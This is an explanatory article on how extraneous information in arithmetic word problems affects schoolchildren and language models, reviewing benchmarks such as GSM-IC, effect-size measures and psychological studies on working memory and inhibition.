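# Extraneous Information in Problem Solving: Students and Reasoning Models Compared

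## What is extraneous information, and how is its effect measured?

Extraneous information is anything in the text of a problem that the solver does not need for the answer and that does not change it. Psychologists and education researchers have studied for decades how it affects schoolchildren who work on word problems, that is, mathematical questions told as short stories. More recently, computer scientists have asked the same about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A typical problem looks like this:

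> A baker takes 5 trays of rolls out of the oven. Each tray holds 12 rolls. By noon the baker has sold 38 rolls. How many rolls are left?

The baker had 5 × 12 = 60 rolls and sold 38, so 22 are left. Now put one more sentence before the question.

| Version | Added sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (none) | 22 |
| Literal distractor | The oven is old. | 22 |
| Numerical distractor | The oven is 8 years old. | 22 |
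| Arguable relevance | 6 of the rolls were a bit burnt. | 22, or 16 if the baker threw the burnt rolls away |

A distractor is extraneous information added to test a student or a model. Both sentences about the oven are distractors. A literal distractor contains only words, while a numerical distractor contains a number the solver could use in a calculation. For example, a careless solver might subtract 8 from 22 and answer 14.

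The oven's age meets both parts of the definition, because the problem can be solved without it and the answer is 22 either way. If the problem also included the sentence "The baker gave 4 rolls to a neighbour," that sentence would meet only the first part. The problem could be solved without it, but removing it would change the answer from 18 to 22, so it is not extraneous. Relevance also depends on the question. If the question were how old the oven will be in two years, the 8 would be essential and the rolls would be extraneous.

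The detail about the burnt rolls is harder to classify as relevant or extraneous. A slightly burnt roll is still a roll, which would leave 22, but a reader who pictures a real bakery may assume that the baker threw the burnt ones away. Researchers disagree over whether a model that subtracts the 6 burnt rolls has reasoned badly or interpreted the sentence as intended. Careful test designers therefore do a relevance audit, in which people or models check that an added statement leaves the answer unchanged.

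Ordinary word problems contain extraneous information too. In *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999) gave Italian schoolchildren a problem about four good friends in a pizzeria who each order a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500 lire. The children had to work out the bill and the change from a 50,000-lire note. The researchers counted the prices, the number of friends, the value of the note and the question as relevant, and the pizzeria and the fact that the friends were good ones as irrelevant. These irrelevant details are extraneous, but they are normal background in a typical fourth-grade exercise, so "distractor" would be the wrong word for them.

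Papers use different names for the same two kinds of irrelevant information. Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi (2005), in *Selective Effect of Inhibition of Literal or Numerical Irrelevant Information in Children*, called them "literal" and "numerical". For "literal", Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues (2002) used "verbal" in *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving*, and Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) used "linguistic" in their review, *Word problems*. The meaning of "non-standard problem" also varies between papers. Daroczy and colleagues also applied the term to problems with several solutions or none, whereas Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language*, used it only for problems with an irrelevant number.

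### Language models and the distractors written for them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. For the baker's problem, the trace might contain the multiplication, a remark that the oven's age does not matter, and the subtraction.

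Developers train this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct ones. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through such training. Comparing plain language models with reasoning models therefore largely means comparing older systems with newer ones.

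A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare models. Much of the work on distractors starts from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary language (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026). In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a benchmark called GSM-IC, which contains 58,052 versions of 100 GSM8K problems. Each version adds one distracting sentence to the original problem, which is otherwise unchanged. The researchers wrote templates for these sentences and varied three features.

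- **Topic.** An on-topic distractor belongs to the subject of the story and an off-topic distractor does not. The oven's age is on topic in the baker's problem; "The baker's sister wears size 8 shoes" is off topic. The line can be generous. In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, Shi and colleagues counted somebody's daily ride to the bus station as on topic.
- **Names.** The sentence may mention someone connected to a character in the problem, such as the baker's sister, or a stranger.
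- **Size of the number.** A number is "in range" if it lies between a tenth of and ten times some number in the problem or its solution. The baker's problem involves numbers from 5 to 60, so every whole number up to 600 is in range. An oven that is 8 years old passes, and an oven that cost 5,000 euros does not.

A distractor can also state a relation between quantities. One GSM-IC problem asks for Jessica's age, and its added sentence compares her age twenty years ago with that of another character's father. A solver could work out the father's age, which the problem doesn't ask for.

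### Length, extra steps and missing information

Every distractor makes a problem longer, but so does wordier phrasing that adds no new fact, such as "Each of the trays that the baker takes out of the oven holds exactly 12 rolls" in place of the original sentence. Daroczy and colleagues list word and sentence length separately from distractors among the sources of difficulty. In the experiment that *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984) describes, 200 sixth graders faced extraneous information, meant to burden their computation, and, as a separate demand, more complex sentences, meant to burden their reading. A strict test of a distractor also needs a control for the length it adds.

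An extra step differs from extraneous information because the solver needs it. If the baker bakes 2 more trays in the afternoon, the answer becomes 46, and anyone who ignores the new sentence gets the problem wrong. Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, added each separately to problems for 140 eighth graders. *Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance Among Elementary School-Aged Children* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), also treats irrelevant information and the number of operations as separate characteristics of a problem.

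Hickendorff combined the two, using one-step and two-step problems that each came with and without an irrelevant number. In a one-step example, 684 contestants from different countries enter a cycling race and 248 drop out. In the version with an irrelevant number, they come from 10 different countries. In a two-step example, Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and spends 24 euros on a box of DVDs, which becomes a box of 3 DVDs. The countries are extraneous in both versions of the cycling problem, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding an irrelevant number to irrelevant words that are already there.

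Some recent benchmarks distinguish steps from distractors with a graph, in which points represent quantities and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that the solver calculates from it. In the baker's problem, arrows lead from the number of trays and the rolls per tray to the 60 rolls baked, and from the 60 baked and the 38 sold to the rolls left. An extra step lengthens the route to the answer, whereas a distractor such as the oven's age adds a point with no route to the rolls left.

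GSM-DC, the benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), works on this principle. Its designers use the size of the graph to set the difficulty and the points off the solution path to set the amount of distraction. A program can then compare a model's steps with the correct path. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) describes a similar generator that varies the length of the text and the complexity of the reasoning separately. A graph makes relevance exact, but the designer must first decide which arrows to draw, such as whether one leads from the burnt rolls to the rolls left.

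Missing information is the opposite case. Without the statement "Each tray holds 12 rolls", nobody can find the answer. In *Text Editing of Algebraic Word Problems*, Low and Over (1990) had tenth graders sort problems by whether the information in them was sufficient, missing or irrelevant. The task tests relevance identification, which is the ability to tell which statements a solver needs, separately from the ability to do the calculation.

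### The paired design

In a paired design, researchers give the same problem with and without a distractor. The numbers, operations, story and question stay the same, so a difference in scores that is too large for chance must come from the added text. If a class instead solved ten problems with distractors and ten different problems without them, worse results on the first ten could be due to harder numbers rather than the distractors. To isolate the effect of the added text, Shi and colleagues left every original sentence in place, whereas some earlier benchmarks had reworded the problem. They also checked by hand that each added sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

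Pairing takes more care with students, since a child who has just solved one version may remember the answer. Hickendorff put problems with identical numbers into two booklets, which the children solved on different days, and changed the stories slightly, so that a cycling race became a running race. The test had 16 versions, which combined the stories, numbers and orders differently. This technique, called counterbalancing, prevents an easier story or practice on the second day from always favoring the same type of problem. Researchers can also randomly assign students to two groups and give each group one version. A model carries nothing over from the clean version if the researcher starts a new conversation, but its answers can vary between runs, so a single pair is weak evidence.

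Studies also differ in where they place the distractor. Shi and colleagues put it just before the question. In one of their studies, Marzocchi and colleagues gave each child four problems with only the essential information and eight with irrelevant information, which came at the beginning in half of them and at the end in the rest.

Researchers can also record the type of error a solver makes. Marzocchi and colleagues counted procedural errors, such as subtracting the oven's age from the number of rolls, separately from calculation errors, such as multiplying 5 by 12 and getting 50. A procedural error may mean that the solver has no sound problem model, which is a mental representation of the situation rather than a list of its numbers and keywords.

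Passolunghi and colleagues read problems aloud and asked the children to repeat only the relevant information. The task draws on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and process information for a few seconds, and on inhibition, the ability to suppress a ready response or keep unwanted information out of mind. In a later session, the children underlined the necessary parts of written problems, which tests relevance identification.

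### Accuracy drop

The accuracy drop is the percentage of problems solved without distractors minus the percentage solved with them. If students solve 80% of the clean problems and 68% of the same problems with distractors, the drop is 12 percentage points. (Relative to the starting 80%, this is a loss of 15%, and the two figures are easy to confuse.)

The drop in accuracy is a net figure. Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs of problems. It solves both versions of 70, only the clean version of 15, only the distractor version of 5, and neither version of 10. Its accuracy falls from 85% on the clean versions to 75% on the distractor versions, a drop of 10 points, although it solves only one version in 20 of the pairs.

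Shi and colleagues use two further measures. Normalized accuracy is the accuracy with distractors divided by the accuracy on the clean problems, so a model that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. Macro accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every distractor version of it. This standard is much stricter, since a model with a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve 20 versions without a mistake only 36% of the time. The difference between clean accuracy and macro accuracy therefore tends to grow with the number of versions, unlike an ordinary accuracy drop.

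### Hedges' g

Studies of students often report Hedges' g, a difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. For two separate groups, Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives this formula:

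g = [(M₁ − M₂) / SD] × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores without and with distractors, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students in the two groups. SD combines the standard deviations of the two groups:

SD = √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

If the clean group averages 80% and the distractor group 68%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both, the difference of 12 points divided by 20 is 0.6. With 50 students in each group, the correction factor is 0.992 and g is 0.595. With 10 in each group, g is 0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen student from the clean group outscores one from the distractor group about 66% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary and prefers a comparison with related effects. The sign of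 g depends only on the order of subtraction, so readers of the 2024 meta-analysis need the labels in its supplement to see which two types of problem each value compares.

When the same students solve both versions, researchers must also choose which standard deviation to divide by. For meta-analyses, Lakens generally recommends the average of the two versions' standard deviations, which leaves the example at 0.6 before the correction. Researchers can also use the standard deviation of the students' individual differences between the two scores. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, that standard deviation is 12.6 points and the effect size is 0.95. The correction also changes slightly. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives its general form as 1 − 3/(4m − 1), where m is the number of pairs minus one for paired scores and n₁ + n₂ − 2 for two groups.

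Converting g to percentage points, or back, requires knowing the standard deviation of the scores. A drop of 12 points is a g of 1.2 in a class with a standard deviation of 10 points and 0.4 in a class with one of 30. A g of 0.6 is a drop of 6 points in the first class and 18 in the second. The standard deviation depends on how much the students differ in ability and on the test, since luck affects a score based on four problems more than one based on forty.

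The difficulty is greater when comparing students with models. A student's score is usually an average over several problems, and g divides by the spread of scores across students. A test of one model has no such spread. Each of the model's answers could be scored as 0 or 100 instead. But if accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, the standard deviation would be about 43 points, and the 12-point drop would give an effect of 0.28, compared with 0.6 for the same drop in the students' scores.

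## How much does extraneous information lower students' scores?

The broadest estimate for children comes from the 2024 meta-analysis *Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance Among Elementary School-Aged Children*, in which Terhi Vessonen and colleagues pooled 69 studies of pupils in grades 1 to 6. Ten of these studies compared problems with and without irrelevant information, yielding 65 effect sizes. On average, children scored lower when the problem contained irrelevant information. The supplement reports an average effect (Hedges' g) of −0.59, with a 95% interval from −0.91 to −0.27. In a class whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this is a drop of about 12 points, with an interval from about 5 to 18.

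The figure of −0.59 includes outliers, which are effect sizes far from the others. In the abstract, the effects of the characteristics that made a significant difference, including irrelevant information, range from 0.39 to 4.26 in absolute value. The main estimate for irrelevant information is therefore at least 0.39 in absolute value.

The size of the effect varies a good deal across the ten studies. If all 65 effect sizes measured one true effect and differed only by chance, a statistic called Q would be around 64, but it is 332. The researchers estimate that the true effect varies with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −1.51 and 0.33, and in roughly one case in ten irrelevant information does no harm or even helps. This range is much wider than the interval from −0.91 to −0.27, which covers only the uncertainty about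 the average. The wider range is the relevant one for a teacher who wants to know how a distractor will affect one class on one test.

Such variation could have many causes. "Irrelevant information" can mean an extra number or an extra phrase, a first grader reads very differently from a sixth grader, and the spread of scores, on which g depends, can differ from study to study. Findings already disagreed when Steacy (1987), in *Rule Induction on Word Problems as a Function of Learner Characteristics*, noted that very few features of word problems had a clear-cut influence on difficulty. Steacy found this unsurprising because researchers had used such different problems and students. Ten studies may be too few to separate all these causes.

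### Comparison with inconsistent wording and extra steps

Vessonen and colleagues also estimated the effects of other features that make word problems harder. These are the supplement's figures for four of them, again with outliers included.

| Feature | Studies | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information | 10 | 65 | −0.59 | −0.91 to −0.27 | 0.47 |
| Extra steps | 6 | 68 | −0.92 | −1.61 to −0.23 | 0.77 |
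| Inconsistent wording | 18 | 86 | −1.04 | −1.38 to −0.69 | 0.57 |
| Realistic considerations | 5 | 7 | −4.26 | −5.81 to −2.70 | 1.41 |

Wording is inconsistent when a keyword suggests the wrong operation. For example, if a baker sold 38 rolls today, which is 12 more than yesterday, how many did the baker sell yesterday? The word "more" suggests addition, but the answer is 38 − 12 = 26. A problem with realistic considerations requires real-world knowledge that the text leaves out. In an example that Hickendorff cites, two children live 17 km and 8 km from the same school, and students are asked how far apart the children live. Experienced students tend to answer 9 km, although the children could live on opposite sides of the school. The effect for such problems is very large, but the estimate is based on only seven effect sizes.

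In *Understanding mathematical word problem-solving skills among elementary schoolers through meta-analyses*, a 2025 lecture at the defence of a doctoral thesis, Vessonen singled out multi-step problems and mismatched wording as ones that children often struggle with. Consistent with this, the average effects of both are larger than that of irrelevant information. However, the intervals overlap, and the one for extra steps is so wide that its true average could be the smallest of the four. The averages also come from different sets of studies, with different children and problems. Daroczy and colleagues point out that a two-step problem usually contains more phrases as well as more arithmetic, so its difficulty may be partly linguistic.

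Comparing the features within a single group of children avoids some of these problems. Hickendorff's test did this with 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6. The pupils solved 48.8% of the ordinary one-step problems, 45.0% of the one-step problems with an irrelevant number, and 35.6% of the ordinary two-step problems. The irrelevant number therefore lowered their success rate by 3.8 percentage points, while a second step lowered it by 13.2 points, more than three times as much.

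### A small effect in Dutch schools

Hickendorff expected irrelevant numbers to make the problems harder, especially for younger children, but concluded that they did not. The percentages of correct answers in each grade were as follows.

| Grade | One step | One step, irrelevant number | Drop | Two steps | Two steps, irrelevant number | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
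| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 2.7 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 7.5 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 2.5 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 3.4 |

The drops are small. Dividing them by the spread of scores within each grade gives effect sizes between about 0.06 and 0.28, most of them far below the average in the meta-analysis. But scores were lower in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if the irrelevant number made no difference.

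A rough calculation from Hickendorff's published figures supports this suspicion. Pupils' scores on the two types of one-step problem correlate at 0.867, so the difference between a pupil's two scores has a standard deviation of about 16 points. With 444 pupils, the average drop of 3.8 points is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average). The ratio is about four for the two-step problems. Chance differences between pupils would very rarely produce ratios this high.

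Hickendorff's own analysis gave a non-significant result (p = 0.42) because her model treats the problems, as well as the pupils, as a sample from a larger population. It therefore tests whether the drop would also appear with other problems of the same kind, which is harder to show because the test contained far fewer problems than pupils. An irrelevant number probably lowered these children's scores on these problems by a few points, but it is uncertain whether it would do so on new problems.

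Dutch pupils may also be unusually well prepared. Dutch schools mostly follow Realistic Mathematics Education, which relies heavily on realistic situations from the start. Hickendorff suggests that the pupils had therefore met a wider variety of word problems than children elsewhere. The small drops may also reflect the design, which added only a number to each problem, not a whole sentence.

### Experiments with older pupils

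Two American experiments by K. Denise Muth found clearer effects. She modelled her problems on those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US survey of what pupils know and can do. In the 1984 experiment, *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems*, extraneous information lowered the accuracy of 200 sixth graders, while more complex sentences had no significant effect. The contrast is useful because a distractor also gives a child more to read. If harder reading were the whole explanation, the complex sentences should have lowered scores as well. (It is only a partial control, since a complex sentence need not be a longer one.)

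In the same experiment, computational ability and reading ability together accounted for 54% of the variance in accuracy among pupils. Of that 54%, 8 percentage points were unique to computation and 14 to reading. The other 32 were shared, because children who calculate well also tend to read well.

In 1992, Muth tested 140 eighth graders, who were older than any of the children in the meta-analysis. Extraneous information and extra steps both reduced their accuracy, so two more years of school had not removed the problem. Muth also had students think aloud as they worked, and their remarks showed several misconceptions about how to solve word problems. Daroczy and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the belief that a solver should use every number in the text.

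### Does the position of the distractor matter?

Only a few researchers have tested whether a distractor is worse at the start of a problem or just before the question. Either is plausible, because a reader at the start can't yet tell what is relevant, and a reader about to reach the question may already have planned a calculation that the distractor interrupts.

Steacy gave 144 word problems, in three sets, to 57 sixth graders from two classes at a suburban school. Some problems contained extraneous information, and its location varied. Steacy also replaced some of the nouns, or both nouns and verbs, with nonsense words. All 144 problems had the same underlying structure, so a student who noticed this could solve every one with a single rule. Steacy wanted to see how quickly students found the rule and how reliably they then applied it.

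The pupils fell into three groups: some did well throughout, some improved greatly from one set to the next, and some did badly throughout. Differences between pupils seem to have outweighed any effect of the distractors or of the other changes to the text. Memory span predicted how fast a pupil found the rule, but test anxiety predicted almost nothing. Pupils with a low opinion of their own academic ability nearly always differed from the rest.

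When all the problems on a test follow the same rule, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that distractors are harmless. A pupil who already knows the rule can pick out the two or three numbers it needs and ignore the rest, and a pupil who solves hardly any problems has few points to lose. Picking out numbers this way is much less useful on ordinary school tests, which mix problems of many structures.

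Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, found that the position of irrelevant information in a word problem affected performance. The participants were 140 third and fifth graders at risk of difficulties with mathematics. Wang's statistical model allowed for differences between children and between problems, and the effect remained after the model accounted for arithmetic skill, nonverbal reasoning, language comprehension, working memory and grade. Wang found no significant interactions, so there was no clear sign that position mattered more for some of these children than for others. Since all of them were at risk, the result may not hold for stronger pupils.

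Other researchers have looked for the skills that help children cope with irrelevant information. In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016), 701 second graders took tests of arithmetic, language, working memory and other abilities in the fall and solved word problems in the spring. Mostly the same skills predicted success on problems with and without irrelevant information. Nonverbal reasoning, the ability to find patterns and rules in material without words, predicted success only on problems with irrelevant information. But a predictor can be statistically significant for one type of problem and narrowly miss significance for the other even when there is no reliable difference between them. When Hickendorff tested the difference directly in older children, nonverbal reasoning was no more important for problems with an irrelevant number than for ordinary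 ones.

### Adults and the wording around an irrelevant number

Research on adults has concentrated on a narrower question. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) put an irrelevant number into each multiplication problem and varied the number and the words around it. In one problem, an architect picks up 16 sketches and then rides an elevator for 7 floors of 9 feet each. The question is how many feet she travels, so the sketches are irrelevant to the answer, 63. But 16 can mislead people because it is the sum of 7 and 9, and people trying to recall a product sometimes recall the sum instead. In other versions, she sets the sketches aside instead of picking them up, or there are 15 sketches instead of 16.

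The foregrounding hypothesis was that readers keep an object more active in mind when the main character is holding or wearing it, so the number attached to the object should interfere more. Participants made more multiplication errors when the character picked up the objects and the number of objects was the misleading sum. The samples were small, though, with 38 people in one experiment and 21 in the other, and errors increased by only about 5%.

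In *Inconsistent operations*, Jarosz and Jaeger (2019) found a different pattern in three experiments with both multiplication and division. The wording made no difference in multiplication problems, but in division problems people made more errors when the character put the objects down or otherwise moved away from them. This effect remained when the researchers removed the irrelevant numbers and kept the words. They concluded that the language caused the errors, because "put down" suggests subtraction, which interferes with division.

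A larger replication in 2021, *When Does the Story Matter?*, supported neither account. In its first study, 205 undergraduates made errors on 9.0% of the problems in which the character kept the objects close and on 9.1% of those in which the character did not. In the second, with 359 undergraduates, the figures were 8.7% and 8.8%. The types of error did not fit either explanation. Of the 1,463 errors that the researchers could classify, only 28 consisted of adding or subtracting by mistake, and 706 of multiplying instead of dividing.

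The researchers who ran the replication could not obtain the original problems, so they wrote similar ones. They also showed each problem all at once instead of in two parts. But they used every story in every condition, while Mattarella-Micke and Beilock seem to have used particular stories only in particular conditions, so a few difficult stories could have produced the original result. Because its samples were much larger, the replication is the better guide to whether this kind of wording matters, and it probably matters very little for simple arithmetic.

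None of these experiments measured whether distractors hurt adults' performance, because every version of each problem contained an irrelevant sentence. The closest comparison is in the second replication study, where the irrelevant sentence in a multiplication problem contained either a number ("5 fingers") or a word ("some fingers"). Participants made errors on 5.4% of the problems with the number and 4.6% of those with the word. The difference of 0.8 points just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but in a second analysis the data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

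Even that comparison might understate the effect in adults generally. The problems needed only single-digit multiplication or the corresponding division, and most participants solved nearly all of them. The researchers also excluded anyone who got fewer than half the problems right, 40 people in the first study and 64 in the second. This removed people who were not trying, but perhaps also some the irrelevant details had confused.

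### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

The evidence is strongest for schoolchildren and for irrelevant numbers added to a problem. Irrelevant information lowers schoolchildren's scores on average, and even the Dutch results, which are the most favourable to the children, point to a drop. The size of the drop in a given class is much harder to predict.

Literal distractors, which contain no numbers, have been studied less than numerical ones. The meta-analysis reports a single average for all irrelevant information, so it doesn't show whether a sentence without numbers lowers scores as much as one with them. Researchers such as Fiorillo and colleagues have compared the two kinds, but mainly to study inhibition.

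Extraneous information can also slow students down, which accuracy does not measure. In *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* (2026), children solved arithmetic problems presented as text alone or with pictures. Irrelevant pictures made them slower but did not change their accuracy, as Berends and van Lieshout had also found. A child can ignore a picture more easily than a number in the middle of a text. Still, on a timed test, a few extra seconds per problem could keep a child from reaching the last ones.

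There is little evidence on students beyond eighth grade. The experiments with adults don't include versions of the problems without extraneous information, and they use arithmetic that most undergraduates find easy. It is also unclear how the effect grows with the number of distractors. Hickendorff added only one irrelevant number to each problem and proposed testing Dutch pupils on problems with several.

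## Do limits of memory and attention explain students' errors?

Three common explanations place the cause in the student's memory, attention or understanding. The 8-year-old oven in the baker's problem shows how they differ.

According to the working memory account, distractors take up limited space in memory. While reading and calculating, a child has to remember 5 trays, 12 rolls on each, 38 rolls sold and, after the multiplication, 60 rolls baked. The oven's age, 8, takes up some of the same space. If space runs out, the child may forget the 38 instead of the 8 and answer 60, or get lost in the middle of the multiplication.

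According to the inhibition account, a reader has to take in the whole text to understand it, so the 8 enters working memory with everything else. A good solver then suppresses it. A child with weak inhibition knows that the oven's age has nothing to do with the rolls, but the 8 is still active in working memory, so the child subtracts it too and gets 60 − 38 − 8 = 14.

In the relevance identification account, the child doesn't realize that the age is irrelevant and subtracts the 8 on purpose. The answer is again 14, so researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the child failed to suppress the number or failed to see that it was irrelevant. They need other evidence, and the accounts lead to different expectations.

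| | Distractors fill working memory | Weak inhibition lets them intrude | The student cannot tell what is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses most | Students with a small working memory | Students who do badly on tests of inhibition | Students who do badly at sorting relevant from irrelevant statements |
| Distractors without numbers | Harmful, since words take space too | Harmful, especially if vivid | Mostly harmless, since there is nothing to calculate with |
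| Three distractors instead of one | Clearly worse | Worse, since there is more to suppress | Little worse, if the students who misjudge three would also misjudge one |
| Telling students what is irrelevant | Some help | Little help, since they already know | Removes most of the harm |

These are tendencies, not strict deductions, and more than one account can be true. Passolunghi and colleagues combined two accounts. In their view, irrelevant information that a child fails to suppress can then overload working memory.

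### The case for inhibition

Passolunghi and colleagues screened 300 fourth graders in Milan and Trieste and chose 15 who were poor at word problems and 18 who were good at them. The groups had the same average age and similar vocabulary scores. The researchers tested both groups in six phases over two school years. These are the main results from the first four phases.

| | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
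|---|---|---|
| Sentence-final words recalled (of 18) | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Other words recalled by mistake | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Relevant details of problems recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details of problems recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Problems solved (of 12) | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Relevant details underlined | 95% | 99% |
| Irrelevant details underlined | 31% | 21% |
| Simple word span | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The first two rows come from a listening span test. The child hears a few sentences, says after each whether it is true, and at the end recalls the last word of every sentence. After a sentence about a cow having four legs and one tail, "tail" is correct and "legs" is an intrusion. Poor solvers recalled about as many words in total as good solvers (14.1 and 14.3), but more of their words were intrusions. They also repeated lists of words as well as good solvers did, which suggests that they did not have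 less storage space.

In a second version of the test, the children listened to lists of words and tapped the table whenever they heard an animal. Both groups remembered the animal words especially well, but those words also intruded most. If intrusions came from faded memories, the best-remembered words should have intruded least.

The same pattern appeared when the children heard word problems read aloud and tried to repeat only what mattered. Irrelevant details made up 23% of what the poor solvers recalled and 11% of what the good solvers recalled. But when the children underlined the necessary parts of similar written problems some months later, the two groups did not differ significantly. Passolunghi and colleagues concluded that poor solvers can recognize irrelevant information but have trouble keeping it out of mind.

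In the last phase, the researchers gave the children a surprise recognition test after another round of the word-list task. The poor solvers were no worse than the good solvers at recognizing the words they should have left out. So the good solvers had probably kept these words out of their answers without forgetting them. The researchers could not determine whether the good solvers had made the words less accessible in memory or held them back when answering.

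The argument's weakest claim is that poor solvers could identify what was relevant. They underlined 31% of the irrelevant details, and the good solvers underlined 21%. With 15 children in one group and 17 in the other, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval of −9 to 29 percentage points for this difference. The children also wrote out the data of each problem, as Italian schools teach them to do. The poor solvers included 16% of the irrelevant details and the good solvers apparently 6% (the published table has ".6", evidently a misprint), and the difference in pattern between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Passolunghi and colleagues conceded that a slight tendency to select irrelevant details could have contributed to the memory results, but the figures are also consistent with a stronger tendency.

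The study also had no versions of the problems without irrelevant details, so it could not show that these details caused any errors. In both problems that the paper quotes from these phases, the child needs every number. The children remembered about twice as much of the problems they solved as of those they did not, but this could be because people remember what they understand. An earlier study by Swanson and colleagues in 1993 found no link between solving problems and remembering relevant rather than extraneous information. Passolunghi and colleagues suggest that its task may have encouraged children to memorize the whole text.

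### Children with attention difficulties

If weak inhibition causes the errors, children with attention difficulties should do as well as other children on problems without distractors but worse on problems with them. Marzocchi and colleagues tested this with 20 fourth and fifth graders whose teachers rated them as inattentive, based on the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 20 other children with similar IQs and schooling. The two groups did equally well on problems with only essential information. On problems with irrelevant information, the inattentive children chose the right procedure less often, whether that information came at the beginning or the end.

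This is better evidence than a difference in overall scores. If the inattentive children had simply been worse at arithmetic or reading, they should have done worse on the clean problems too. But each child was given only four clean problems, too few to reveal a modest difference.

A second study, with 19 inattentive children and 18 others, compared six problems containing irrelevant numbers with six containing irrelevant words. The inattentive children made more procedural errors than the others on both kinds, but the groups differed less clearly in calculation errors. A simple shortage of memory space doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should also have disrupted the calculations. The irrelevant words disturbed the inattentive children more than the numbers did. Marzocchi and colleagues suggest that words rich in meaning are harder to suppress. A detail about a birthday party,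 for instance, may set off more associations than the number 8.

Fiorillo and colleagues added a third group, children with an arithmetic learning disorder. All the children recalled the relevant information in each problem before solving it. The results below compare the two clinical groups with normally achieving children.

| | ADHD | Arithmetic learning disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled more irrelevant numbers | Yes | Yes |
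| Recalled more irrelevant words | Yes | No significant difference reported |
| More harmful when solving problems | Words | Numbers |

The children with ADHD remembered both irrelevant words and irrelevant numbers, but the words hurt their problem solving more. So what a child remembers by mistake doesn't perfectly predict what will lead to a wrong answer. Fiorillo and colleagues propose that irrelevant words overload memory, whereas irrelevant numbers may prompt the child to carry out the wrong calculation. That second kind of error doesn't require a memory failure, since a child who is unsure which operation to use may just work the extra number into the calculation.

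### Three studies that found no role for inhibition

By the late 2010s, some studies had linked inhibition to solving word problems and others had found no link. Jeremy Ng's doctoral thesis in Singapore tested four possible reasons for the disagreement. Inhibition might matter only when problems contain irrelevant information, or only one type of inhibition might matter. The results might also depend on the children's age, or on whether researchers compare groups or study differences across a whole sample.

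In the first of three studies in *Inhibition and math problem solving in the primary school years* (Ng, 2019), 134 eleven-year-olds worked on word problems with zero, one or three pieces of irrelevant information, either numerical or literal. Ng also tested two types of inhibition (holding back an automatic response and resisting interference from material that had been relevant earlier), as well as working memory, computation and the ability to identify relevant information.

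In all three studies, numerical distractors lowered performance and literal ones did not. Success at solving problems was related to the ability to identify relevant information, but not to either type of inhibition. It also had some links to working memory and computation, which depended on age. In the third study, numerical distractors affected children of poor and average mathematical ability about equally.

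The first study also found that one irrelevant number did as much harm as three. This is awkward for the working memory account, since three numbers take up more space than one. It is also informative about the students. Suppose that every irrelevant number had an independent 10% chance of misleading a student who would otherwise have answered correctly. One number would then spoil 10% of these answers, and three would spoil 27%. If the harm stays the same, the students who resist the first number must mostly resist the others too. That is what one would expect if some students can tell which numbers a problem requires and others can't. (A study of 134 students could still have missed a small increase.)

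The finding that literal distractors are harmless conflicts with the two Italian studies of children with attention difficulties. The simplest explanation is that irrelevant words mainly trouble children with such difficulties, while irrelevant numbers trouble a much wider range of children. Inhibition would then be a good explanation for only a minority of pupils. But the studies also differed in language, age and problems, and nobody has tested children with and without attention difficulties on the same problems in a large sample.

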